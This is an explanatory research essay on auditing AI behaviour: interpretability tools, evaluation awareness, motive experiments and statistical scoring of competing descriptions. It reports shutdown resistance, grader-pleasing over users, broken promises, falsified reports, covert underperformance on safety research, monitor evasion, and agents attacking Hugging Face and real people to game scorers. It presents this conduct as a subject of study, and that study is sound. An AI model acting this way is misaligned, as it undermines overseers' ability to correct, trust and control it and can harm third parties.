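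Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true, first with the transcript alone and then with one of three tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder writes descriptions of them, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. The score is the probability of ranking a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Gemma, the score was 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

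The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In other cases the tools helped, for instance by showing that Gemma had memorised a wrong explanation of a piece of code.

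Similar tools have helped auditors in earlier experiments, in which researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. Such training often leaves traces unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, which stand out in the activations. The causes that CHIVE finds are ordinary parts of the prompt, so they don't stand out in this way. The negative result also applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

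Training a model on the results of earlier edits worked better. Two Qwen models trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour did about as well as Opus 4.8 on new cases. They probably weren't introspecting, because when Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Training models to explain themselves in open-ended answers was less successful, since the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, often mistaken details.

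### When the model suspects a test

A test on which the descriptions disagree shows how a model behaves in deployment only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, puts this in doubt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help overseers catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

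A model can consider that it is in a test without acting differently. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, which looked inside the model for awareness that shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published little about how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect of awareness.

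Awareness can also distort a comparison between two prompts. Suppose an assistant takes a forbidden shortcut in 40 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing and in 5 per cent when it suspects a test. An auditor deletes a deadline from the prompt. The deadline itself has no effect, but the edited prompt looks artificial, and suspicion rises from 20 to 80 per cent of runs. The shortcut rate changes as follows:

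before: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%

after: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

The auditor would conclude that deadlines cause shortcuts, with an apparent effect of 21 percentage points. Comparing how often the model mentions a test in each version would help detect the problem, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning,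 restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to models often misjudging what a test is for. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one changed the rate in the opposite direction. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would have heeded in deployment.

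A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this, but the wording of its prompt may explain why. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the earlier Fable 5.1. Because the line also hinted at what the test measured, it may have worked in the same way as Hsu and Arnesen's statements of the objective. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

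A model can also use the belief that it is being tested as an excuse for bad behaviour. During a cybersecurity test at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replications in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This fits the description that the model attacks only because it mistakenly believes nobody will be hurt. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. That counts against the mistaken-belief description, although a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes while working.

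Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a model considers in 96 per cent of cases that it may be in a test, a team that discarded those cases would have only 4 per cent left.

### What unannounced data from real use can add

One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI has built a tool on top of Petri, an auditing toolbox, to simulate realistic deployment environments. Williams and colleagues start from real ChatGPT conversations, partly because opening messages from actual users give models less reason to suspect a test. But the replay is still a simulation once the model starts using tools, as their large error on calculator hacking showed.

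Realistic prompts also go out of date. WildChat, the main source for CHIVE, consists of older public conversations, and OpenAI warns that such conversations may not reveal the same failures, or failure rates, as current use. CHIVE's main runs also limited replies to 500 tokens and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they provide little evidence about agents that work on a task for hours. Karvonen and colleagues repeated parts of the study with simulated audits from Petri and with reasoning switched on. Their main conclusions held, but evidence from current users is still needed.

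Records of actual use avoid the problem of staging. A team could search them for budget disputes and see whether the rate of deference is closer to 0.9 or 0.3. If it matches the rate in the team's own tests, evaluation awareness probably didn't matter much for this behaviour. A difference would show that the tests were unrepresentative in some way, though it wouldn't identify how. Hsu and Arnesen make this kind of comparison by matching evaluation tasks with real decisions that depend on a similar distinction, and they have begun to track the gap between the two sets of results.

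Records are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody has controlled what varies. Users who argue about budgets may be more insistent than users who argue about laptops, and the assistant may be responding to their insistence. A developer can address this by randomly assigning users one of two versions of a system prompt, provided that both versions are harmless and its privacy terms allow the analysis. Differences between users should then average out, and the model still receives only ordinary conversations. Records also can't show how a model would act in a situation that hasn't yet arisen, such as its first chance to switch off its own monitoring, so a team still needs staged tests for those cases.

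## Disputed motives and the experiments that tested them

Researchers can't edit a motive out of a prompt, so they test for it by changing something it should respond to, such as whether a task is finished or what the model believes about its grader. Without such an experiment, they can easily read too much into a vivid transcript. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdote and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

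Four recent disputes show how much experiments can add to the transcripts. They concern models that resisted shutdown, favoured their grader over their developers, did poor work on safety research, and broke into another company's systems.

### Resistance to shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some OpenAI models interfered with their own shutdown. The models had to solve simple maths problems. After the third, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. In one version, the prompt also told the models to allow this. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied, but codex-mini failed to comply in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1.

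At least three descriptions fit these results. The models may value their own survival. They may want to finish the task, and resist because a shutdown would prevent it. Or they may be unsure which of two conflicting instructions has priority. Palisade's write-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, refers to an old prediction that AI systems would resist shutdown to achieve their objectives, which is closest to the second description.

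The predictions differ once the task is done. A model that values survival should still resist shutdown, and resist harder if it expects to be deleted, while a model that only wants to finish the task has no reason left to resist. The predictions may also differ when the prompt states which instruction takes priority, since a model that was merely confused should then comply.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) tested both conditions in a close copy of Palisade's environment, running each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

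| Version | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Added statement that this instruction takes precedence over all others | 100% |
| Same statement, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The low figure in the top row is partly due to a strict measure. The researchers counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even a brief look at the files, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The researchers also ran the last three versions 500 times each on o3 and o4-mini and saw no resistance. Resistance could still be too rare to show up in so few runs.

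Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may come from clearer directions rather than clearer priorities. The clarified prompt also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Gemini may also not have taken the threat of deletion seriously, in which case self-preservation would not explain its failure to comply. In 89 per cent of the cases where it failed to comply despite advance notice, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

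Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer prompts of its own, which reduced resistance but did not end it. Google DeepMind ran those prompts in its environment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's own. In a 2026 follow-up that included a demonstration on a robot, Palisade again found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials without eliminating it. Clearer instructions helped in every study, but how much they helped depended on the wording. One critic doubted that the original prompt was ambiguous, and asked whether someone told to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who tried take their pen would hide the pen.

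The two teams disagree less than these results suggest. A Palisade researcher later wrote that both sides attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never claimed to have found a survival motive. Palisade titled its later paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. The most informative version of the experiment therefore moved the shutdown to the end, so that the model was still shut down but had no unfinished task, and the resistance disappeared.

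How far the behaviour will spread remains in dispute. One commenter argued that the models had recognised that a shutdown would get in the way of their goal, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, a clear instruction overrides the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write one for every situation. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the results can be explained by the narrower reasoning that this shutdown would prevent this task, without any general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter saw no real difference, since a more capable model could apply the narrow reasoning to many more tasks. Both positions fit all the results above, but they would lead to different forecasts about long tasks with no instruction about shutdown, which these experiments did not include.

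The evidence also supports few conclusions about AI models in general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Another commenter suggested that reasoning models act as if a hidden grader will score them at the end of every task. This would explain why moving the shutdown had an effect, because a model that has already submitted its answers can't raise its score. To test this explanation, researchers would have to change what a model believes about its grader.

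### Pleasing the grader or serving users

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Developers try to make it reward what they and their users want, so a model trying to score well and a model trying to serve people will usually act alike. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by teaching models that the grader rewards something different from what people want. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

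The simplest way to teach a model what each party prefers would be to state it in the prompt, but the model may not believe the statement or may take it for a test. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 that the grader and the users wanted different styles of code, in one run it treated the contrast as a test and wrote what the users wanted. They therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented memos, news articles and papers that all treat a false claim as true. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

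Teaching a model only about the grader would leave the motives hard to tell apart, because a model that wants to serve users may infer that they like whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught that European Union law preferred a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

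The solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops − rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions

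A positive gap means that the model's behavior agrees more often with the grader, and a negative gap means that it agrees more often with users. If the model is following its own habits, the gap should be near zero, because the habits affect both rates equally.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, noting that the original model already favoured the grader and that training did move it towards users. That is plausible, but it suggests that a change in the gap is better evidence than its absolute size.

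They then compared four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets.

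Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents put OpenAI's grader in conflict with its leadership.

| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if the model pleases the grader | Often breaks the promise | Rarely breaks it |
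| Forecast if it serves the leadership | Rarely breaks it | Often breaks it |
| Forecast if it values honesty regardless | Rarely breaks it | Rarely breaks it |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint behaved as forecast for a model that pleases the grader. The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and by 2.1 for the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate close to 87 per cent before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It mostly stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

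Other evidence from the same run is less clear. In tests that put the grader's preferences in the prompt or in a file, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 and 42 per cent of transcripts, a difference that shows little of the growth measured with the belief method. The checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in only 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, so a search for such remarks would miss some of the behaviour. In a separate study, OpenAI did find that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models, even in games.

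Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The documents never mentioned this way of cheating. Even so, the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding-style choice was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the more reward-seeking of the two, which gives the measure some independent support.

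The method can't show why a model cares about its grader. A reward-seeker that wants approval for its own sake and a schemer that seeks approval to protect another goal would produce the same gap. The experiments also covered only one training run and mostly short tasks. And something missing from the documents, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, might influence the model more than the grader does.

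### Poor work on safety research

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, unwilling to do it, or secretly sabotaging it. OpenAI faced this question after its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with matched coding tasks, in which Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the prompt presented the work as capabilities research and about 10 per cent when it presented the work as safety research.

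The tasks were matched, so the two rates should have been about equal if inability were the whole explanation. The safety wording probably didn't make the tasks inherently harder, because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. But inability may still explain most of the failures, since Astra left about 84 per cent of the items incomplete even under the capabilities framing. The framing accounts for the 6-point gap between the two rates, which is more than a third of Astra's completion rate on the capabilities version.

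It is harder to separate an ethical objection from sabotage. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks gave grounds for such doubts, such as requests for help in teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. But Astra did worse work without saying so. "It objected" and "it sabotaged the task" can both be true, because the first gives a possible reason for the poor work and the second describes how Astra acted. The evidence fits a model that objected and hid its objection.

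It is more informative to contrast an objection to particular tasks with a wish to obstruct safety research in general. If Astra objects to particular tasks, the gap should be large for work on evading monitors and close to zero for harmless safety work, such as fixing a chart in a safety report. If it wants to obstruct safety research, the gap should also appear on harmless tasks, especially those that would help people oversee Astra itself. Another useful test would be to give the model an explicit option to refuse. A model that had stayed silent because it saw no acceptable way to object should then start to refuse openly, while one that wanted the research to fail would have little reason to.

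An association between doubts and poor work can't replace such tests, because a task's content could cause both. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not identify the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but this does not establish deliberate concealment. A monitor can also miss poor work that nobody tried to hide, since weak research often looks like an honest failure. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, but this finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it is evidence about ability rather than motive.

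### The motives of the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The attack had nothing to do with those instructions, so investigators asked why the agents did it. The agents may have been looking for answers to their tasks or trying to learn how the test was scored.

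Nobody had designed an experiment to separate these motives, but the records were unusually detailed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels per agent.

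| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 100 agents received 367 labels in total, between three and four each. The two most common labels applied to 97 and 89 agents, so at least 86 agents had both. When the AI model had to assign each agent one primary motive, it chose understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

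Many of the agents seem to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool the scorer. They had already worked out how to generate the correct flags, but held back because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and METR thinks that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Stolen solutions would often have been useless, because many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

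Not all the records fit the description that each agent cared only about its own score. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that put them at risk of failing those tasks. One agent described leaving information for others as altruistic. Some of the agents that took this risk believed they were already disqualified, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the behaviour might be a trained habit rather than concern for others. METR did not investigate this possibility.

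The records are clearer evidence against the idea that the agents misunderstood their instructions, an explanation that was well supported in the shutdown case. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of its task, and many recognised that it was not. One agent reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

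All these figures depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model METR used, read the transcripts. Sol was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents, and METR did not have time to check its motive labels carefully. METR found that Sol made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A sympathetic reader might prefer "wanted to understand the scorer" to "wanted to steal the answers", which would make the 60 per cent figure too high.

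A team could learn more about the agents' motives by giving half of them the scorer's full code in a sealed copy of the test. Agents that were only curious about the scoring should lose interest in attacking, while agents that wanted to pass should use the code to cheat, or keep looking for answers if the code didn't help. But about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI has since restricted, and METR could not query it.

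OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and an opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test measures how often a model oversteps, but not why. A model trying to get answers could produce the 48 per cent figure, and so could one trying to understand the scorer.

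### When two motives act together

The belief experiment separated the two motives most clearly because they called for opposite actions. The researchers could also reverse each party's preference and check that the behaviour reversed with it. The shutdown study removed possible reasons for resisting one at a time, which tested the survival explanation well but the other two less well. In the safety-research case, OpenAI changed only the framing, which showed that something about safety work mattered but not what. The Hugging Face records included no controlled change.

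The shutdown results are also a reminder that "which motive?" can be the wrong question. The compliance rates for Gemini can be arranged by two conditions:

| | Priority not stated | Priority stated |
|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished | 7% or 84%, depending on advance notice | 100% |
| Task finished | 100% | Not tested |

Resistance appeared only when the task was unfinished and the prompt did not say what took priority. Removing either condition stopped the behaviour, just as removing either "max" or "min" stopped Gemma's coding error. A drive to finish tasks and an unclear instruction are therefore parts of one explanation, in which the drive leads to resistance because no clear instruction prevents it.

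The Hugging Face motives seem to be linked differently, with one a means to the other. In such cases, a more useful question is what the agent would do if it got the means without the end, or the end by another route. For example, if the agent stops investigating the scorer once it has a passing grade, it was not curious about scoring for its own sake.

The warning from Summerfield and colleagues applies least to the belief experiment, which compares rates across hundreds of runs against predictions stated in advance for each motive. Højmark and colleagues also print striking excerpts of models reasoning about their graders, but they label these as cherry-picked and do not base the main result on them. The warning applies most to the account of the Hugging Face agents' motives, which depends on an AI model's interpretation of what other AI models wrote. The number of transcripts does not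 fix this, because an interpreting model with a consistent bias would repeat the same mistake across them.

Palisade Research, whose shutdown experiments prompted much of this debate, accepts part of the criticism. It writes in *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal from December 2025, that current behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can act in a certain way but reveal too little about when and why. It plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically. One of its researchers has added that readers should ask how hard a team searched before it found a behaviour, because a long enough search will turn up a prompt for almost anything. Palisade found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt.

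Evidence that a behavior can occur can still be enough for some decisions. A company that learns its agents can break into another firm's servers has reason to tighten security, whatever their motive. Motive matters much more when choosing a remedy in training. Clearer prompts may be enough for a confused model, but a model that acts to satisfy its grader would need different treatment, since training it to keep promises might only teach it that graders reward promise-keeping.

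The same caution should apply to reassuring descriptions. "It was confused by its instructions" and "it wanted to survive" are both claims about the model's state, and a sympathetic reader can find support for the first in a transcript as easily as for the second. The confusion explanation is credible in the shutdown case because the behaviour changed when Google DeepMind changed the instructions.

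## Scoring descriptions and checking whether each adds information

Experiments on motives work best when two descriptions predict opposite actions. Often, though, both descriptions are partly right, and the team has a large set of conversations to check them against. The team can score the forecasts made from each description, then combine the forecasts to see whether one description adds information that the other lacks.

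### The logarithmic score

The assistant in the earlier example defers to users in 80 per cent of disagreements in advice chats and 20 per cent in coding tasks. Suppose description A is now "it usually defers about personal matters" and description B is "it usually holds firm about code". Someone using only A might forecast a 0.8 probability of deference in advice chats and, with no information about coding, 0.5 in coding tasks. Someone using only B might forecast 0.5 in advice chats and 0.2 in coding tasks.

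The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. In base 2 the unit is the bit. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.32 if the assistant defers and −2.32 if it holds firm, while a coin's forecast of 0.5 always scores −1. Higher is better, and a certain and correct forecast scores 0. On average, A's score in chats is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72

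In coding tasks, description A does no better than a coin flip. With equal numbers of chats and coding tasks, A and B both average about −0.86 bits per case.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which rates language models as forecasters, calls a scoring rule "proper" if a perfect forecast gets the best expected score. The logarithmic score is proper, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If A's forecast for chats were 0.95 instead of 0.8, its average score there would fall from −0.72 to −0.92. Counting correct guesses wouldn't reveal the difference, because both forecasts amount to guessing "defers" every time. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) makes the same point about forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99.

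The main alternative to the logarithmic score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1). It is also proper, but it hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose one description gives a harmful act a probability of 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in 1,000,000, and the act occurs. Their Brier penalties are 0.998 and 0.999998, while their logarithmic scores are about −10 and −20 bits. A description that implies "never" gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity after a single incident. That suits safety work, but one mislabelled transcript would have the same effect, so a team may want to set a minimum probability in advance.

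Whichever score the team uses, it should apply it only to cases that the description's author has not seen.

### Bayes factors and Vuong's test

A Bayes factor is the probability that one description gave to all the results, divided by the probability that the other gave to them. In base 2, its logarithm is the difference between the two total scores. With 200 chats and 200 coding tasks, the Bayes factor for A over B simplifies to

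4^(k − m)

where k is the number of coding tasks in which the assistant defers and m is the number of chats in which it holds firm. We should expect about 40 of each. If k happens to be 45 and m is 40, the Bayes factor is 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1 in favour of A, although the two descriptions score equally well in the long run. The calculation is correct, but it compares the two descriptions on the assumption that one of them is right, and here neither is.

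The economist Quang Vuong proposed a test in 1989 that doesn't need this assumption. It tests whether two models are equally close to the truth, and its standard form applies when neither model is a special case of the other. The team takes the difference in logarithmic score for each case, averages it and divides by the standard error. In this example, the average is 0.025 bits in A's favour and the standard error is about 0.043, so the ratio is 0.6, below the usual threshold of about 2 for a real difference. When one model is a special case of the other, the differences can shrink to zero, and the ratio needs a different threshold.

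### Charging for complexity

Neither a score nor Vuong's test takes account of how complicated a description is. The minimum description length principle does, by treating a description as a way to compress data. In its simplest version, which Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, we choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to record the data D using H. L(D|H) equals the total logarithmic score with the sign reversed. Suppose a combined description, "it defers about personal matters and holds firm about code", takes 40 more bits to state than A. It needs 0.14 fewer bits to record each case, so it becomes the better choice after about 290 cases.

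The figure of 40 bits depends on the reader, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. Grünwald notes that the difference in length between two general-purpose languages has a fixed limit, so it matters little with enough data but can decide the result in small samples. Verbal descriptions have the same problem. "It behaves like a cautious civil servant" is short only because the reader already knows a lot about civil servants. A team could measure length by the probability that a language model assigns to the text, since a text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. If the model already assigns a relatively high probability to assistants deferring more about personal matters, the extra clause might take only 10 bits, and the combined description would save more bits than it adds after about 70 cases.

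*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), which models how people learn, pairs each hypothesis in plain English with a Python program. The program determines the forecasts, so they don't depend on how someone reads the words. But the prior still favours short English descriptions, and a description's length depends on the language used. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that different measures of simplicity, such as the length of an explanation and the length of the shortest program that generates it, may rank explanations differently.

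Flexibility needs a separate penalty. "It defers at one rate in chats and another in coding" lets the team fill in two rates after seeing the results. To calculate the penalty, we take each possible set of results, find its probability under the rates that fit it best, add up these probabilities and take the logarithm of the sum. Grünwald and Roos (2019) note in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the penalty is zero for a statistical model that contains a single set of forecasts and grows as more are added. For 200 chats and 200 coding tasks, the penalty for leaving two rates open is about 8 bits. With five yes-or-no conditions and a separate open rate for each of the 32 combinations, it would be about 75 bits.

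In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) shows that this penalty can matter even when a researcher scores forecasts on unseen data. Cueva used two economic theories to simulate the sure amounts that people would find as attractive as various gambles, with 50 gambles in each dataset. Both theories have two adjustable parameters, but one can fit many more patterns of valuation. When the stricter theory had generated the data, minimum description length identified it in 99 per cent of simulations, compared with 68 per cent for cross-validation, which tests forecasts on held-out data, and 48 per cent for methods that count parameters. When the more flexible theory had generated the data, every method was right at least 99 per cent of the time.

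A description such as "it pursues its own goals" is flexible because someone can choose the goals after reading the transcripts. Nobody can calculate the penalty for this flexibility until the person who wrote the description lists the patterns of behaviour it allows. Asking for that list may be more useful than calculating the penalty.

### Forecast encompassing

Scores rank descriptions, but a lower-ranked description may still contain something that the best one lacks. Economists test for this with forecast encompassing, which goes back to Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*. They wanted a way to check large models of the economy for which more conventional tests might not be feasible. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, define the idea through a weighted average of two forecasts:

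mix = w × (forecast from A) + (1 − w) × (forecast from B)

One forecast encompasses another if the best mix of the two gives it all the weight. If the weight w on A is near 1, B is redundant; if it is near 0, A is redundant; and if it is clearly between the two, each adds information. A team should choose the weight on one set of cases and score the mix on another.

| Forecaster | Forecast in chats | Forecast in coding | Average score (bits per case) |
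|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.86 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.86 |
| Even mix of A and B | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.80 |
| A in chats, B in coding | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.72 |

The best weight here is 0.5, and the even mix beats either description alone, so each adds information. If we mixed A with the coin instead, the best weight on A would be 1, because the coin's forecast is no better than A's in coding and worse in chats. Mixing A and B gains only 0.06 bits per case, which is about twice the standard error with 200 new cases, so a team would want several hundred.

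The rule in the last row gains another 0.08 bits per case because it uses each description only where it is informative. The even mix instead moves A's good forecast for chats from 0.8 to 0.65 and B's good forecast for coding from 0.2 to 0.35. Such a gain suggests that the descriptions differ in scope, with each right about its own kind of conversation. If A and B had captured different cues within the same conversations, such as the topic and the user's persistence, mixing would help in both kinds of conversation and switching between descriptions would add little. As with any added condition, the rule must also improve forecasts on new conversations.

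### How a weight can mislead

The weight depends on which cases the team collects. If 90 per cent of the disagreements came from chats, the best weight on A would be about 0.93, and the team might conclude that B is nearly redundant, even though only B would be informative about coding. The mix would beat A by just 0.002 bits per case, while the rule would beat A by 0.028. Fitting a separate weight for each kind of conversation guards against this mistake.

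Overconfidence can also make a useless forecast look informative. Suppose someone reads the combined description and forecasts 0.95 in chats and 0.05 in coding. The direction is right, but the numbers are too extreme. The best mix of these forecasts with the coin gives the coin a weight of one third, since

⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.8

and the same weights bring the coding forecast to 0.2. The coin knows nothing about the assistant, and its only contribution is to make the other forecast less extreme. Clements and Harvey found that tests in which the weights must add up to 1 can mislead in this way. They prefer to fit a constant and a free weight for each forecast:

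mix = a + b₁ × (first forecast) + b₂ × (second forecast)

The constant can then correct the overconfidence, so the coin adds nothing. In the simulations, this version was the most dependable overall, but with few forecasts it too often indicated added information where there was none.

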